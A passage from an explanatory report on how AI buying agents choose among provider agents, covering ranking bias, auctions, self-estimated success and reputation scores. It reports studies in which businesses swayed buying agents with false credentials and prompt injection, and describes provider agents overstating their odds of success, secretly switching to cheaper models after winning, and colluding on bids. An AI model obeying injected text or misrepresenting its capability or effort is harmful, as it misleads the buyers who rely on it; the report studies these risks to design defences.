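| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains 0.1 stars in its rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving up a row helped a seller about as much as halving the price. All three models favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 also preferred the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand half. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A company that updates its assistant may therefore change its suppliers without meaning to.

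Allouah and colleagues also asked a second AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. But the average gain in market share ranged from 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, and one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

### A simulated market: Magentic Marketplace

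In these experiments the agent reads a list and chooses, but in a real market it can also ask questions, which the providers' agents can answer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University built such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) to see how well the whole process works.

Each customer has an assistant agent that can search, send messages, receive offers and pay. Each business has a service agent that replies to messages and makes offers. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses in two markets, one for Mexican restaurants and one for contractors. The larger version of each market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The search results don't show whether a restaurant meets these conditions, so the assistant has to ask.

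A purchase counts as a success only if it includes everything the customer wanted:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a customer who pays $18 for the right meal gains $22. A customer who wanted live music and pays $18 at a restaurant without it loses $18. Welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

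The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the open models GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b. Newer models have replaced all of these and those that Faghih and Allouah tested, so the exact figures probably do not hold for an assistant in use today.

**Search quality.** With perfect search, each assistant received the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest welfare possible. With realistic search, the assistant wrote its own queries and paged through results ten at a time, ranked by matching words. Every model did worse, especially the open ones. The commercial models still beat two simple rules: picking at random among businesses that sold the right items, and picking the cheapest of those without checking the other requirements. Qwen3-14b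 did badly under both kinds of search. It sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought without comparing businesses.

Raising the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market cut welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that when an assistant contacts more unsuitable businesses, it gets more unsuitable offers early on and then accepts one.

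The researchers also gave some businesses manipulative descriptions. These used false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injection at two strengths. Prompt injection is text written to look like instructions to the agent reading it.

| Model | False credentials, invented popularity, scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
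| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the liar | Often all payments went to the liar |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b | More payments, especially for false credentials and popularity | Often all payments went to the liar |

This is more encouraging than the results on tool descriptions, where praise easily swayed GPT-4.1. The difference is possibly because the assistants in the market could question the businesses before paying, while the models in the tool test had little information beyond the descriptions.

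**First offers.** With three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each list position about equally often, but they strongly preferred whichever business made an offer first. Across the models, the first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third often almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of a fast reply at 10 to 30 times. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

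The ratios measure the reward for speed, not how much customers lose by it. If the offers are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first. Rewarding speed hurts customers when a provider has to choose between a quick offer and a careful one. Suppose A takes a minute to read the shop's code before it quotes, while B quotes $1.50 for every job within a second. An assistant that accepts the first reasonable offer will hire B before A has finished reading, and A's operator will soon learn to skip the reading.

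### Paid placement

A registry can also sell its top places. In the ACES experiment, the models were slightly less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored", but an advertiser buys a better position along with the label. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 3.4, and the label cuts them by about 13%. Together, the two effects nearly triple the odds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they almost cancel out.

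The danger for the shop is that B's operator, which saves money by doing poor work, can spend some of it on a higher place. Lacerda Benevides and Dos Reis designed their Sponsored Discovery proposal, a final-year project at the University of Campinas in Brazil, to limit this. It gives each agent the score

S = m × (0.25m + 0.20b + 0.15t + 0.40r)

where m is how well the agent matches the task, b is what it bids for visibility, t is a trust rating based on things like attestations, and r is its reputation. All four lie between 0 and 1. Reputation depends on the share of recent tasks the agent got right, with extra credit for correct answers that were quick and cheap. The highest score wins the task. Since m multiplies everything else, a poor match lowers the value of every other advantage.

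Suppose m is 0.90 for an agent in the right field and 0.55 for any other, as in the proposal's test, and every agent has a trust rating of 0.50. A translation agent with A's reputation now bids the maximum for the shop's repair job.

| Agent | Match | Bid | Reputation | Sum in brackets | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Translation agent | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
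| B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Without the multiplication, the translation agent would beat A by 0.73 to 0.64. With it, A easily beats the translation agent, but B ranks first. The formula stops an agent in the wrong field from using a high bid to outrank an equally reputable one in the right field, but it does much less to stop a bad agent in the right field from buying a higher rank. B's reputation is 0.30 lower than A's, and B can make up for that by bidding 0.60 more. The translation agent also ranks above C, because C is new and has no reputation, so the protection against agents in the wrong field depends on their rivals having a track record.

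The researchers tested the proposal with five agents built on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. The agents answered multiple-choice questions from many academic fields. Each run had 1,000 questions, and the researchers repeated every setup ten times. They compared the formula with three simpler ones in three scenarios. In the first, all the agents were honest. In the second, one agent claimed expertise in every field, opened with a high bid and answered at random. In the third, one agent was accurate but slow and expensive.

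| Ranking rule | Correct answers, all honest | With a fraud | With an expensive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid only | 43.9% | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| Bid plus match | 44.8% | 35.0% | 46.1% |
| Bid, match, trust and reputation, added | 44.7% | 41.2% | 46.2% |
| The same, multiplied by match | 46.2% | 43.4% | 47.3% |

Most of the protection against the fraudulent agent came from reputation. Multiplying by the match added 2.2 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. Using the match without reputation did slightly worse than ranking by bid alone, because in this test each agent declared its own field and the fraudulent agent declared all of them.

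Lacerda Benevides and Dos Reis acknowledge several limits. The fraud keeps winning tasks until enough bad answers accumulate, and it can start again under a new name. A more careful cheat could claim only the fields in which it performs just well enough to keep a tolerable reputation. They also tested only five agents, far fewer than a real registry would have to rank. In the scenario with the fraud, the formula earned the platform 80 units of revenue per run, compared with 202 for ranking by bid alone. The researchers argue that better results would attract more business in the long run, but a registry that needs money this year may prefer to rank by bid alone.

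### Making the shortlist harder to steer

**The assistant's own software can shuffle the shortlist before the model reads it.** This gives every provider a fair chance over many jobs, though any single job may still go to whichever agent is listed first. When Allouah and colleagues instead told the model to ignore position, the top places kept most of their advantage. Three candidates can be listed in six orders, so the software could run the model on all six and choose the agent it picks most often. If the pick changes with the order, the model has no firm reason to prefer any of them.

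The same method shows whether position or wording already affects an assistant's choices. The company can replay 300 old shortlists of three, with the agents in each one in random order. If position has no effect, each position should win about 100 times. If the first position wins 180, position is deciding many of the choices. The company can then replay the shortlists with the sales talk removed from the descriptions. If B wins far fewer jobs, it was winning the others because of its wording.

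**The software can wait for several offers**, holding them all back until three have arrived or a deadline has passed, and then show them to the model together, in random order and without arrival times. This removes the advantage of replying quickly, though the evidence is indirect, since Bansal and colleagues measured the bias but did not test this remedy. Their results also suggest keeping the list short, because assistants did best with three good candidates and worse with 100. Waiting does not help the shop detect B's false claim, which still makes B look like the best buy.

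A registry could replace free text with fixed fields for price, response time and success rate, which would leave less room for praise. But the format alone is not enough. When Allouah and colleagues gave the models a plain data list instead of a web page, position and badges still affected their choices. Telling the models to ignore position and put price first helped more. They then gave much more weight to price and less to badges, although some position bias remained.

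The shop can go further because it knows its criterion, which is the price plus $20 times the chance of failure. Ordinary code can calculate this from the fields and sort the candidates, so their order in the list and the wording of their descriptions can't affect the result. If the success rate in B's field were 60%, the code would choose A. But someone other than the provider has to supply that rate. Faghih and colleagues suggest something similar for tools, which is to give models records of how each tool has performed for others. They doubt that training models to resist clever wording will solve the problem, since a description has no necessary connection to what the tool does.

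**Registries could set test tasks.** Lacerda Benevides and Dos Reis suggest that a registry send each new agent a few test questions before listing it, but they did not try this. Twenty test repairs each from A, B and C would cost $160 at their normal prices, which a registry could spread over 1,000 buyers at 16 cents each. On average, A would pass 19 of its 20 repairs and B would pass 12, and C would have its first track record.

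## Taking bids for a task

The shop's assistant can take bids from the agents on its shortlist, much as in the Contract Net protocol. It announces the deadline, the payment terms and the tests that a fix must pass. Each bid includes a price and sometimes a claimed chance of success. The assistant's software scores the bids and awards the job to the best one, and the winner is paid only if its patch passes the tests.

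The repair in this section is smaller than the earlier ones. A spends $0.40 on computing per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while B spends $0.10 and succeeds 60%. C does not bid. A working fix is worth $5 to the shop, and a failed attempt neither helps nor harms it. An agent that fails earns nothing and owes the shop a $2 penalty.

### Three auction rules

A provider needs to know the lowest price at which it does not lose money on average. If it succeeds with probability p, a price of b brings in p × b, which has to cover the computing cost and the expected penalty. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, use the resulting breakeven bid:

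b = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

For A this is (0.40 + 2 × 0.1) / 0.9, or $0.67. For B it is (0.10 + 2 × 0.4) / 0.6, or $1.50. B's computing costs a quarter as much as A's, but B has to charge more because it fails four times as often.

**Lowest price.** The lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount it bid. A would make no profit by bidding $0.67, so it does better to guess B's bid and go slightly lower. If A guesses too high and bids $1.90, B can win with a bid of $1.60, and the shop gets the worse agent.

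In a **second-price** auction, the lowest bidder still wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. If A bids its breakeven price of $0.67 and B bids $1.50, A gets the job and earns $1.50 if it succeeds. A has no reason to bid any other amount, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. Any bid below $1.50 would earn A the same $1.50, and a higher one would lose it a profitable job. If B had bid $0.50 instead, A could win by bidding $0.40, but it would then expect to earn 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45 against expected costs of $0.60. In practice, A can only bid its estimate of its breakeven price, which will be wrong if it misjudges its costs or its odds of success.

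**Scoring.** The assistant ranks bids by expected gain, so a more expensive agent can win on quality. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) subtracts each provider's stated cost from the expected value of hiring it. If a working fix is worth $5, A, with a 90% chance of success, scores 0.9 × $5 − $0.40 = $4.10, and B, with a 60% chance, scores 0.6 × $5 − $0.10 = $2.90. A wins and receives $1.60, the highest cost it could have stated without falling behind B. Honest bidding is best here for the same reason as in the second-price auction. But the assistant has to know each agent's chance of success, and in this version it pays the winner even if the fix fails.

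### What one overconfident bid costs

Suppose the shop uses the second-price rule, and B estimates its chance of success at 95%. B's breakeven bid falls to (0.10 + 2 × 0.05) / 0.95, or $0.21. B wins and receives A's bid of $0.67 if it succeeds, which it does 60% of the time.

The price and the penalty only move money between the shop and the agents, so the total value of the job is the expected value of the fix minus the computing cost. That total was $4.10 with A and is $2.90 with B, a loss of $1.20. Who bears that loss depends on whether the shop can collect the penalty.

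| Outcome | Shop | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B bids accurately, A wins | $3.35 | $0.75 | $0 | $4.10 |
| B is overconfident and pays its penalties | $3.40 | $0 | −$0.50 | $2.90 |
| B is overconfident and vanishes after failing | $2.60 | $0 | $0.30 | $2.90 |

When B pays, the shop ends up five cents better off than it would have been with A. B loses an average of 50 cents per job, so its operator has a strong reason to correct the estimate. When B can vanish without paying, the shop loses 75 cents per job compared with hiring A, and B profits from its mistake.

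The result is worse if none of the bidders expect to pay the penalty when they fail. A's breakeven bid is then $0.40 / 0.9 = $0.44 and B's is $0.10 / 0.6 = $0.17, so B wins even when it knows its odds of success exactly. In this example, A is the lowest honest bidder only if the penalty is above $0.50 and the bidders expect to pay it if they fail, which usually requires a deposit.

### How well agents know their own odds

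Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether AI models can supply the numbers the formula needs. They gave six models 93 bug reports from well-known open-source Python projects. Before each attempt, the model stated its chance of fixing the bug in one try and the number of tokens (the units of text model providers charge for) it expected to use.

| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Tokens expected | Tokens used |
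|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The models were about equally good at the work and differed mainly in how confident they were. Only the two Claude models predicted their success more accurately than a baseline that assigned every task the average success rate. All six underestimated their token use. If A underestimated its costs by a factor of eleven, as GPT-5-mini did, it would bid $0.26 for the shop's job rather than $0.67.

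Fradkin and Krishnan turned these estimates into breakeven bids with a $2 penalty. Each model bid separately against a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1, and won at that price if it had bid less. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they solved the same share of tasks. Gemini won more because it was more confident. The penalty adds about $0.15 to a bid at Gemini's 92.9% confidence, but $1.16 at GPT-5.2's 63.2%, which is above the highest possible limit. An accurate estimate of 80.6% would have added $0.48.

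The models earned less than they would have with full information, which would have let them decline the tasks they couldn't solve. GPT-5.2 made $0.006 per task instead of $0.385, and Gemini made $0.303 instead of $0.391. Gemini's profit looks too high, however. Its income was at most about $0.40 per task, and its penalties would have been about $0.33 if it failed as often on the jobs it won as on the others. The reported profits therefore seem to leave out part of the penalty, so the win rates are more reliable.

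Showing the models their own record made their confidence more accurate but did not raise their profits. Before each estimate, the model received a short note stating its success rate on the other tasks, its usual confidence and how much it tended to underestimate its token use. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. The average gap between confidence and success, measured over groups of similar estimates, fell from 10.7 to 6.2 percentage points. Average profit hardly changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The note corrected the models' general level of confidence, but to bid well they also need to know which jobs they are likely to fail.

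The problem is more obvious on harder tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 27% of the time, but when it reviewed finished patches, it put their chance of being correct at 61% on average. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks after giving itself a 99% chance before starting. That estimate was slightly higher than its estimate on the MarketBench tasks, where it solved 81%. A buyer that adjusted Gemini's estimates based on its results on easy tasks would still greatly overestimate its chance of success on hard ones.

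Kaddour and colleagues also measured whether the models' estimates before starting distinguished the tasks they solved from the tasks they failed. They paired tasks that a model solved with tasks that it failed. Opus had given the solved task a higher chance of success in 64% of pairs, GPT-5.2-Codex in 62%, and Gemini in 53%. Guessing would give 50%, and with 100 tasks the margins of error are wide.

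Newer models have replaced all of these and may judge their chances better. The evidence on more recent models concerns predictions of token use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents systematically underestimate their token use when asked to predict it stage by stage. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks that they ran repeatedly, the ranges that agents gave before starting were supposed to contain the real token use 90% of the time but did so 52.7% of the time.

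Better self-knowledge may not fully solve this problem, because the same agent can use ten times as many tokens on one run of a task as on another. Ouyang and colleagues trained separate forecasting software on past runs. Its forecasts had about 28% less error than those of the best alternative once a job was under way, but were slightly worse on average before the start, when an agent has to bid.

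### Auctions inside one company's system

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for real work on 50 of the tasks. Each model named a price and a chance of success, and the software gave the job to the bid with the highest score:

score = p × (value − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

If the first model failed, a different one made a second attempt. The penalty for failing rose with the chance of success that the model had stated in its bid.

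| Who did the work | Tasks solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Six models, chosen by auction | 29 |
| The same auction, run again | 23 |
| The auction, with each model shown its record | 28 |
| Six models, with GPT-5.2-pro assigning the tasks | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with better tools | 37 |

The first auction solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2 did alone, but two runs of the same auction differed by six, so this experiment cannot show whether bidding helps. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute much of the drop in the second run to Gemini, whose aggressive bids won it jobs that other models would have done better. Tools made a larger difference than any method of choosing a model. In the last row, GPT-5.2 could run the tests and revise its patch, while in the other rows each attempt was a single patch written without testing.

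*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) corrects the bids before comparing them. The system splits a question into steps and collects each model's stated confidence for each step. A calibrator, trained on public test questions with known answers, replaces that confidence with the past success rate of similar claims on similar tasks. The system then subtracts a weighted cost and picks the model with the highest result. If model B's past claims of 95% came true 60% of the time, the calibrator enters 0.60 for B. Model A, with a calibrated 0.90, then wins unless B is cheaper and the buyer puts a very high weight on cost.

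For grok-4-1, calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues used five sets of questions to compare auctions between two models against the better model working alone.

| Questions | Better model alone | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
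| MMLU-Pro (many academic fields) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (figures in research papers, strict score) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

Without calibration, the auction did worse than the single model on four of the five sets. With calibration, the gains were uneven. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps accounts for half of the 3.8-point gain. Another 1.2 points came from telling the calibrator which answers were right, which a real buyer often cannot do. The largest gain was on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the right figure and the other at reasoning about it. On SciCode, where the calibrator's training questions were a poor match, calibration raised the auction to about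 the single model's level.

A buyer can also choose an agent by the plan it proposes. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, did this with four versions of the open model Qwen3, priced from $0.05 to $0.36 per million tokens. Each agent writes a short plan for the task. The software estimates the plan's cost from the agent's price and the plan's length, since long plans tend to mean long jobs. To estimate its value, the software combines ratings from 0 to 5 by all four agents, including the plan's author, with a measure of how much information the text carries. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins. Agents cheaper than the winner may then revise their plans after reading winning and losing plans from similar past auctions.

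On search tasks, this system got 67.3% right, compared with 63.8% for the largest agent alone. On coding tasks it got 61.1%, compared with 58.4%. It used the largest agent 52% less and cut overall costs by 35%. Writing and judging the plans took under 1% of the computing cost. Four other methods of assigning tasks, which do not look at plans, were less accurate on both kinds of task. The evidence for a gain from plans is therefore stronger than the evidence for a gain from stated confidence in the live MarketBench auction, though Alazraki and colleagues tested only one family of small models.

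In each of the three systems, one operator runs all the models, and no model gains by winning a bid. The shop's candidates, however, belong to other companies, which gain if their agent wins.

### Bidders with their own interests

B's operator could make B claim a 95% chance of success on every job. A calibrator trained on the results would correct this to 60%, but an identical claim for every job wouldn't show the buyer which ones suit B. The operator could also pay a strong model to write an impressive plan and have a cheap one carry it out, in which case the jury would rate a model that doesn't do the work.

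The assistant could ignore such claims and learn success rates from completed jobs, but this can also undermine honest bidding. If a low bid wins A more jobs early on, it also affects what the assistant learns about A and its rivals, and so who wins later. A may then gain by bidding below its cost for a while. Chen and colleagues propose two remedies for providers that each submit one bid for a long series of jobs.

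In the first method, the assistant starts with a trial period in which it hands out jobs without looking at the bids, at a fixed price that covers any agent's costs. It then freezes its estimates of quality and uses them for all later awards and payments. Honest bidding is exactly optimal, but the trial is long. With three agents and 1,000 jobs of one kind, the formula sets aside 145 jobs for it. In the second method, the assistant freezes only the estimates that determine payments and keeps learning which agents to hire. This shortens the trial to roughly 55 jobs, and under certain conditions an agent can gain only a little by lying.

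Agents choosing a provider will find it hard to avoid some experimenting. In *COALESCE*, Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which agents outsource work to save money. It cut costs by 20.3% when it sometimes tried a provider at random, and by only 1.9% when it did not. The tests used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, but a new provider would still need a first customer.

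Bhatt and colleagues note that the family of auctions that includes the second-price rule can also be vulnerable to collusion among bidders. Suppose A bids its usual $0.67 and B agrees to bid $4.90. A wins and earns $4.90 on success instead of $1.50, which raises its expected profit from $0.75 to $3.81, and it can pay B a share. The shop's expected gain falls from $3.35 to $0.29. B has no reason to break the agreement, because it would have to bid below $0.67 to win and would then lose money.

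The same deal is less stable under the lowest-price rule. A would have to bid $4.90 itself, so B could undercut it by bidding $4.80 and expect to make $1.98. The shop can also set a maximum price. With a limit of $2, the shop would still expect to gain $2.90 if the agents colluded. If the assistant's records show losing bids clustered just below the limit while the same few agents take turns winning, those agents may be colluding.

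### Getting the winner to make an effort

After winning the auction, A could still secretly switch to a cheaper model. If it then performed like B, it would spend $0.10 and succeed 60% of the time, saving $0.30 but lowering its chance of success by 30 percentage points. A therefore stays with the better model only if success is worth at least $1 more to it than failure, counting both the price it would earn and the penalty it would avoid.

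At a price of $1.50 with a $2 penalty, A is $3.50 better off if it succeeds than if it fails, so it does the job properly. If A wins at $0.70 and the shop cannot collect a penalty, A expects to make $0.23 with the better model and $0.32 with the cheap one. Bargaining the price down can therefore lead an agent to use the cheap model when it would otherwise have done the job properly. The $1.60 from the scoring auction gives A no incentive to do the job well, because A receives it even if it does nothing.

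Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study how to pay a provider that secretly picks both a model and a number of tokens. More tokens raise accuracy, with diminishing returns, up to a ceiling that depends on the model. Payment per token rewards the provider for long-winded work and for using a cheaper model. They instead give the provider a share of the result's value. The provider switches to the better model once its share passes a threshold.

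In one test, Sreenivas and Larson used two small Llama models on competition mathematics. The smaller model reached at most 50% accuracy, and the larger reached 82% at four times the price per token. In theory, the provider should switch to the larger model at a share of 37%, and a learning program in the provider's role switched at 41%. For another pair of models, no share was enough, because the better model used too many tokens before it produced any correct answers. Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the prices so that a threshold would exist, so the percentages show how the incentive works, not what share real providers would need.

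A buyer that uses an auction faces both hidden quality and hidden effort. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) analyzes this case for payments that depend on success, with no penalties. An agent works only if the payment is at least its cost divided by its chance of success, which is $0.44 for A and $0.17 for B. Only this ratio affects the agent's incentives. An agent that spent $0.20 and succeeded 45% of the time would have the same ratio as A, so it would accept the same offers but fix half as many bugs. A $2 penalty for failure, if the buyer could collect it, would distinguish the two, because the weaker agent would have to bid $2.89.

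Bollini and colleagues show that for a single task, the buyer can quickly find the most profitable hiring rule. The rule adjusts each agent's expected contribution for what the buyer has to pay to get honest reports, then hires the agent with the highest result or nobody. With N agents and K possible types of each, the buyer is guaranteed only 1/(NK) of what it would earn if it knew every agent's type. For three agents with four types each, that is a twelfth. In the worst case no rule does much better, and offering one agent a price fixed in advance achieves the same minimum.

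With several tasks, there may be no best rule, because the buyer can keep raising its profit by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for them, without ever reaching the maximum. These results also assume that each agent has accurate estimates of its cost and its odds of success, which the MarketBench models did not have.

*Auctions with Contract Design* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines an auction with a reward for quality. In its model, bidders invest in quality before they know whether they have won, as an agent might by studying the shop's code before bidding. As the number of bidders grows, the best reward approaches the full value of the quality to the buyer, who gets the money back through the auction.

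For the shop, that would mean promising the full $5 for a working fix and selling the right to attempt it. A would pay up to $4.10 and B up to $2.90, so A would win and pay $2.90 in advance. The assistant would not need to know either agent's success rate. If B believed its success rate was 95%, it would outbid A, pay $4.10 and lose an average of $1.20 per job. Having already paid, it could not avoid the loss by disappearing. But the agents would need money up front, and the shop could save $5 by rejecting a good patch, so both sides would have to trust whoever ran the tests.

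### When an auction is worth holding

The shop could also skip the bidding and always hire A, or pay both agents to try and use whichever patch works. Fradkin and Krishnan compare these options in a simple model in which each agent knows, before bidding, whether it can do the job. The cheapest capable agent then wins, and nobody makes a hopeless attempt. If the failures of A and B are unrelated, the model gives these totals for the shop's repair:

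| Method | Chance of a fix | Computing cost | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hire A | 90% | $0.40 | $4.10 |
| Pay A and B to try | 96% | $0.50 | $4.30 |
| Auction, each agent knows whether it can succeed | 96% | $0.20 | $4.60 |
| Auction, B always overconfident | 60% | $0.10 | $2.90 |

The auction is best when the agents have information about the particular job that the assistant lacks. If each agent's only information were its average success rate, A would win every time, and the auction would do no better than a standing order. Running both agents is attractive when attempts are cheap, a test can identify the working patch, and the agents fail on different jobs. If B never succeeded where A failed, B's attempt would be wasted, and the total would fall to $4.00.

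Real agents fall between the last two rows. Suppose B says before each job whether it can do it, and A gets the jobs that B declines. If B's answers are equally reliable for jobs it can and cannot do, they must be right at least 78% of the time for the auction to beat always hiring A, and 87% of the time to beat running both. For yes-or-no answers, this percentage is equivalent to the pairwise comparison score used by Kaddour and colleagues, and the best model they tested reached 64%. If B's answers are no more reliable than that, the shop should hire A every time or pay both to try.

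## Turning past conduct into a reputation score

Agents predict their own success badly, so the shop's assistant needs evidence from their past jobs. To turn that evidence into a reputation score, somebody first has to decide whether each job succeeded. Software then combines the results, usually giving recent ones more weight. Suppose for now that every reviewer reports honestly and that the job is again the original repair, for which A charges $4, B $1.50 and C $2.50. A bad fix costs the shop $20.

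### What counts as a success

The simplest outcome is pass or fail. The assistant runs its tests on the patch and records 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. But a patch that passes every test can still double-charge a customer a week later, so a rating made on delivery can be too high.

Many jobs have no such test, and a language model often judges the work instead. Its judgments can be consistent without being accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) covers tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. An AI judge that scored the same work twice agreed with itself 98.2% of the time, but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

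Detailed criteria seem to help AI judges. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge that worked from such criteria agreed with humans on 96% of 941 decisions. The kind of question also matters. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three AI judges with human annotators on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The judges did well on narrow checks, such as whether an agent had read a file, but struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking a long log from start to finish.

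Collecting more reviews does not correct a judge's bias. Suppose the judge accepts every good patch and three-quarters of the bad ones. A's recorded success rate rises from 95% to 99%, and B's rises from 60% to 90%. The expected cost appears to be $4.25 for A and $3.50 for B, so the shop hires B, however long the records are.

### From results to a score

The plain mean divides successes by trials. Its weakness shows when C has completed three jobs, all successfully, and A has succeeded in 95 out of 100. The Beta score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed for online reputation in 2002, corrects for short records:

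Beta score = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

| Agent | Record | Mean | Beta score | Expected cost using the mean | Expected cost using the Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.94 | $5.00 | $5.18 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | $2.50 | $6.50 |

The mean favors C, but the Beta score favors A. Three successes are weak evidence, since even B could get three in a row by luck. C would need six straight successes to be the cheaper choice under the Beta score.

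An agent with s successes and f failures gets a score of (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), as if it had started with one success and one failure. The formula assumes that, before the first job, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the probability density of a rate p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. This is a Beta distribution, and its average is the agent's score.

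A single score still doesn't show how much evidence supports it. C's 0.80 could also come from 79 successes in 98 jobs, which would leave much less doubt about what the next buyer will get. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) therefore tracks both the score and the size of the record behind it.

### Letting old results fade

Suppose A finished its 100 jobs 90 days ago and has since done 20 more, of which only 12 succeeded. If all the results count equally, A's Beta score is 108/122, or 0.89, which is far above its recent success rate of 60%.

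With a half-life of 30 days, a result loses half its weight every 30 days, so one from 90 days ago counts for one-eighth as much as a new one. The 95 old successes now count as 11.9 and the five old failures as 0.6. The score becomes (11.9 + 12 + 1) / (12.5 + 20 + 2), or 0.72.

Fading can also lower an agent's score just because it has been idle. If A had taken no jobs in those 90 days, its score would have fallen from 0.94 to 0.89. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) avoids this by fading the imaginary success and failure along with the real ones. An idle agent's score then stays the same, but it rests on less evidence, so new results change it faster.

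Another option is to count jobs instead of days. *MiniRep* (2026), a study of debates between AI agents, calculates one of its scores by adding 0.85 times the old score to 0.15 times the latest result. A single failure would cut A's score from 0.94 to 0.80. An agent that nobody observes keeps its score indefinitely, even if its operator replaces the model.

### Weighting raters by their own standing

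The Beta score counts every rater equally. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed giving more weight to raters whom others trust. They designed it for file-sharing networks and assumed that a peer that supplies good files is also likely to rate others honestly.

Suppose A, B and C also hire one another for parts of their jobs. Each agent counts its good experiences with each of the others, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative total as zero. It then divides each total by the sum of its totals, so that the trust it gives adds up to 1.

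| Rater | Good minus bad jobs | Trust given |
|---|---|---|
| A | B: 1, C: 3 | B: 0.25, C: 0.75 |
| B | A: 4 | A: 1.00 |
| C | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 0.50, B: 0.50 |

An agent's score is the trust it receives from each rater, multiplied by that rater's own score:

- A's score = 1.00 × B's score + 0.50 × C's score
- B's score = 0.25 × A's score + 0.50 × C's score
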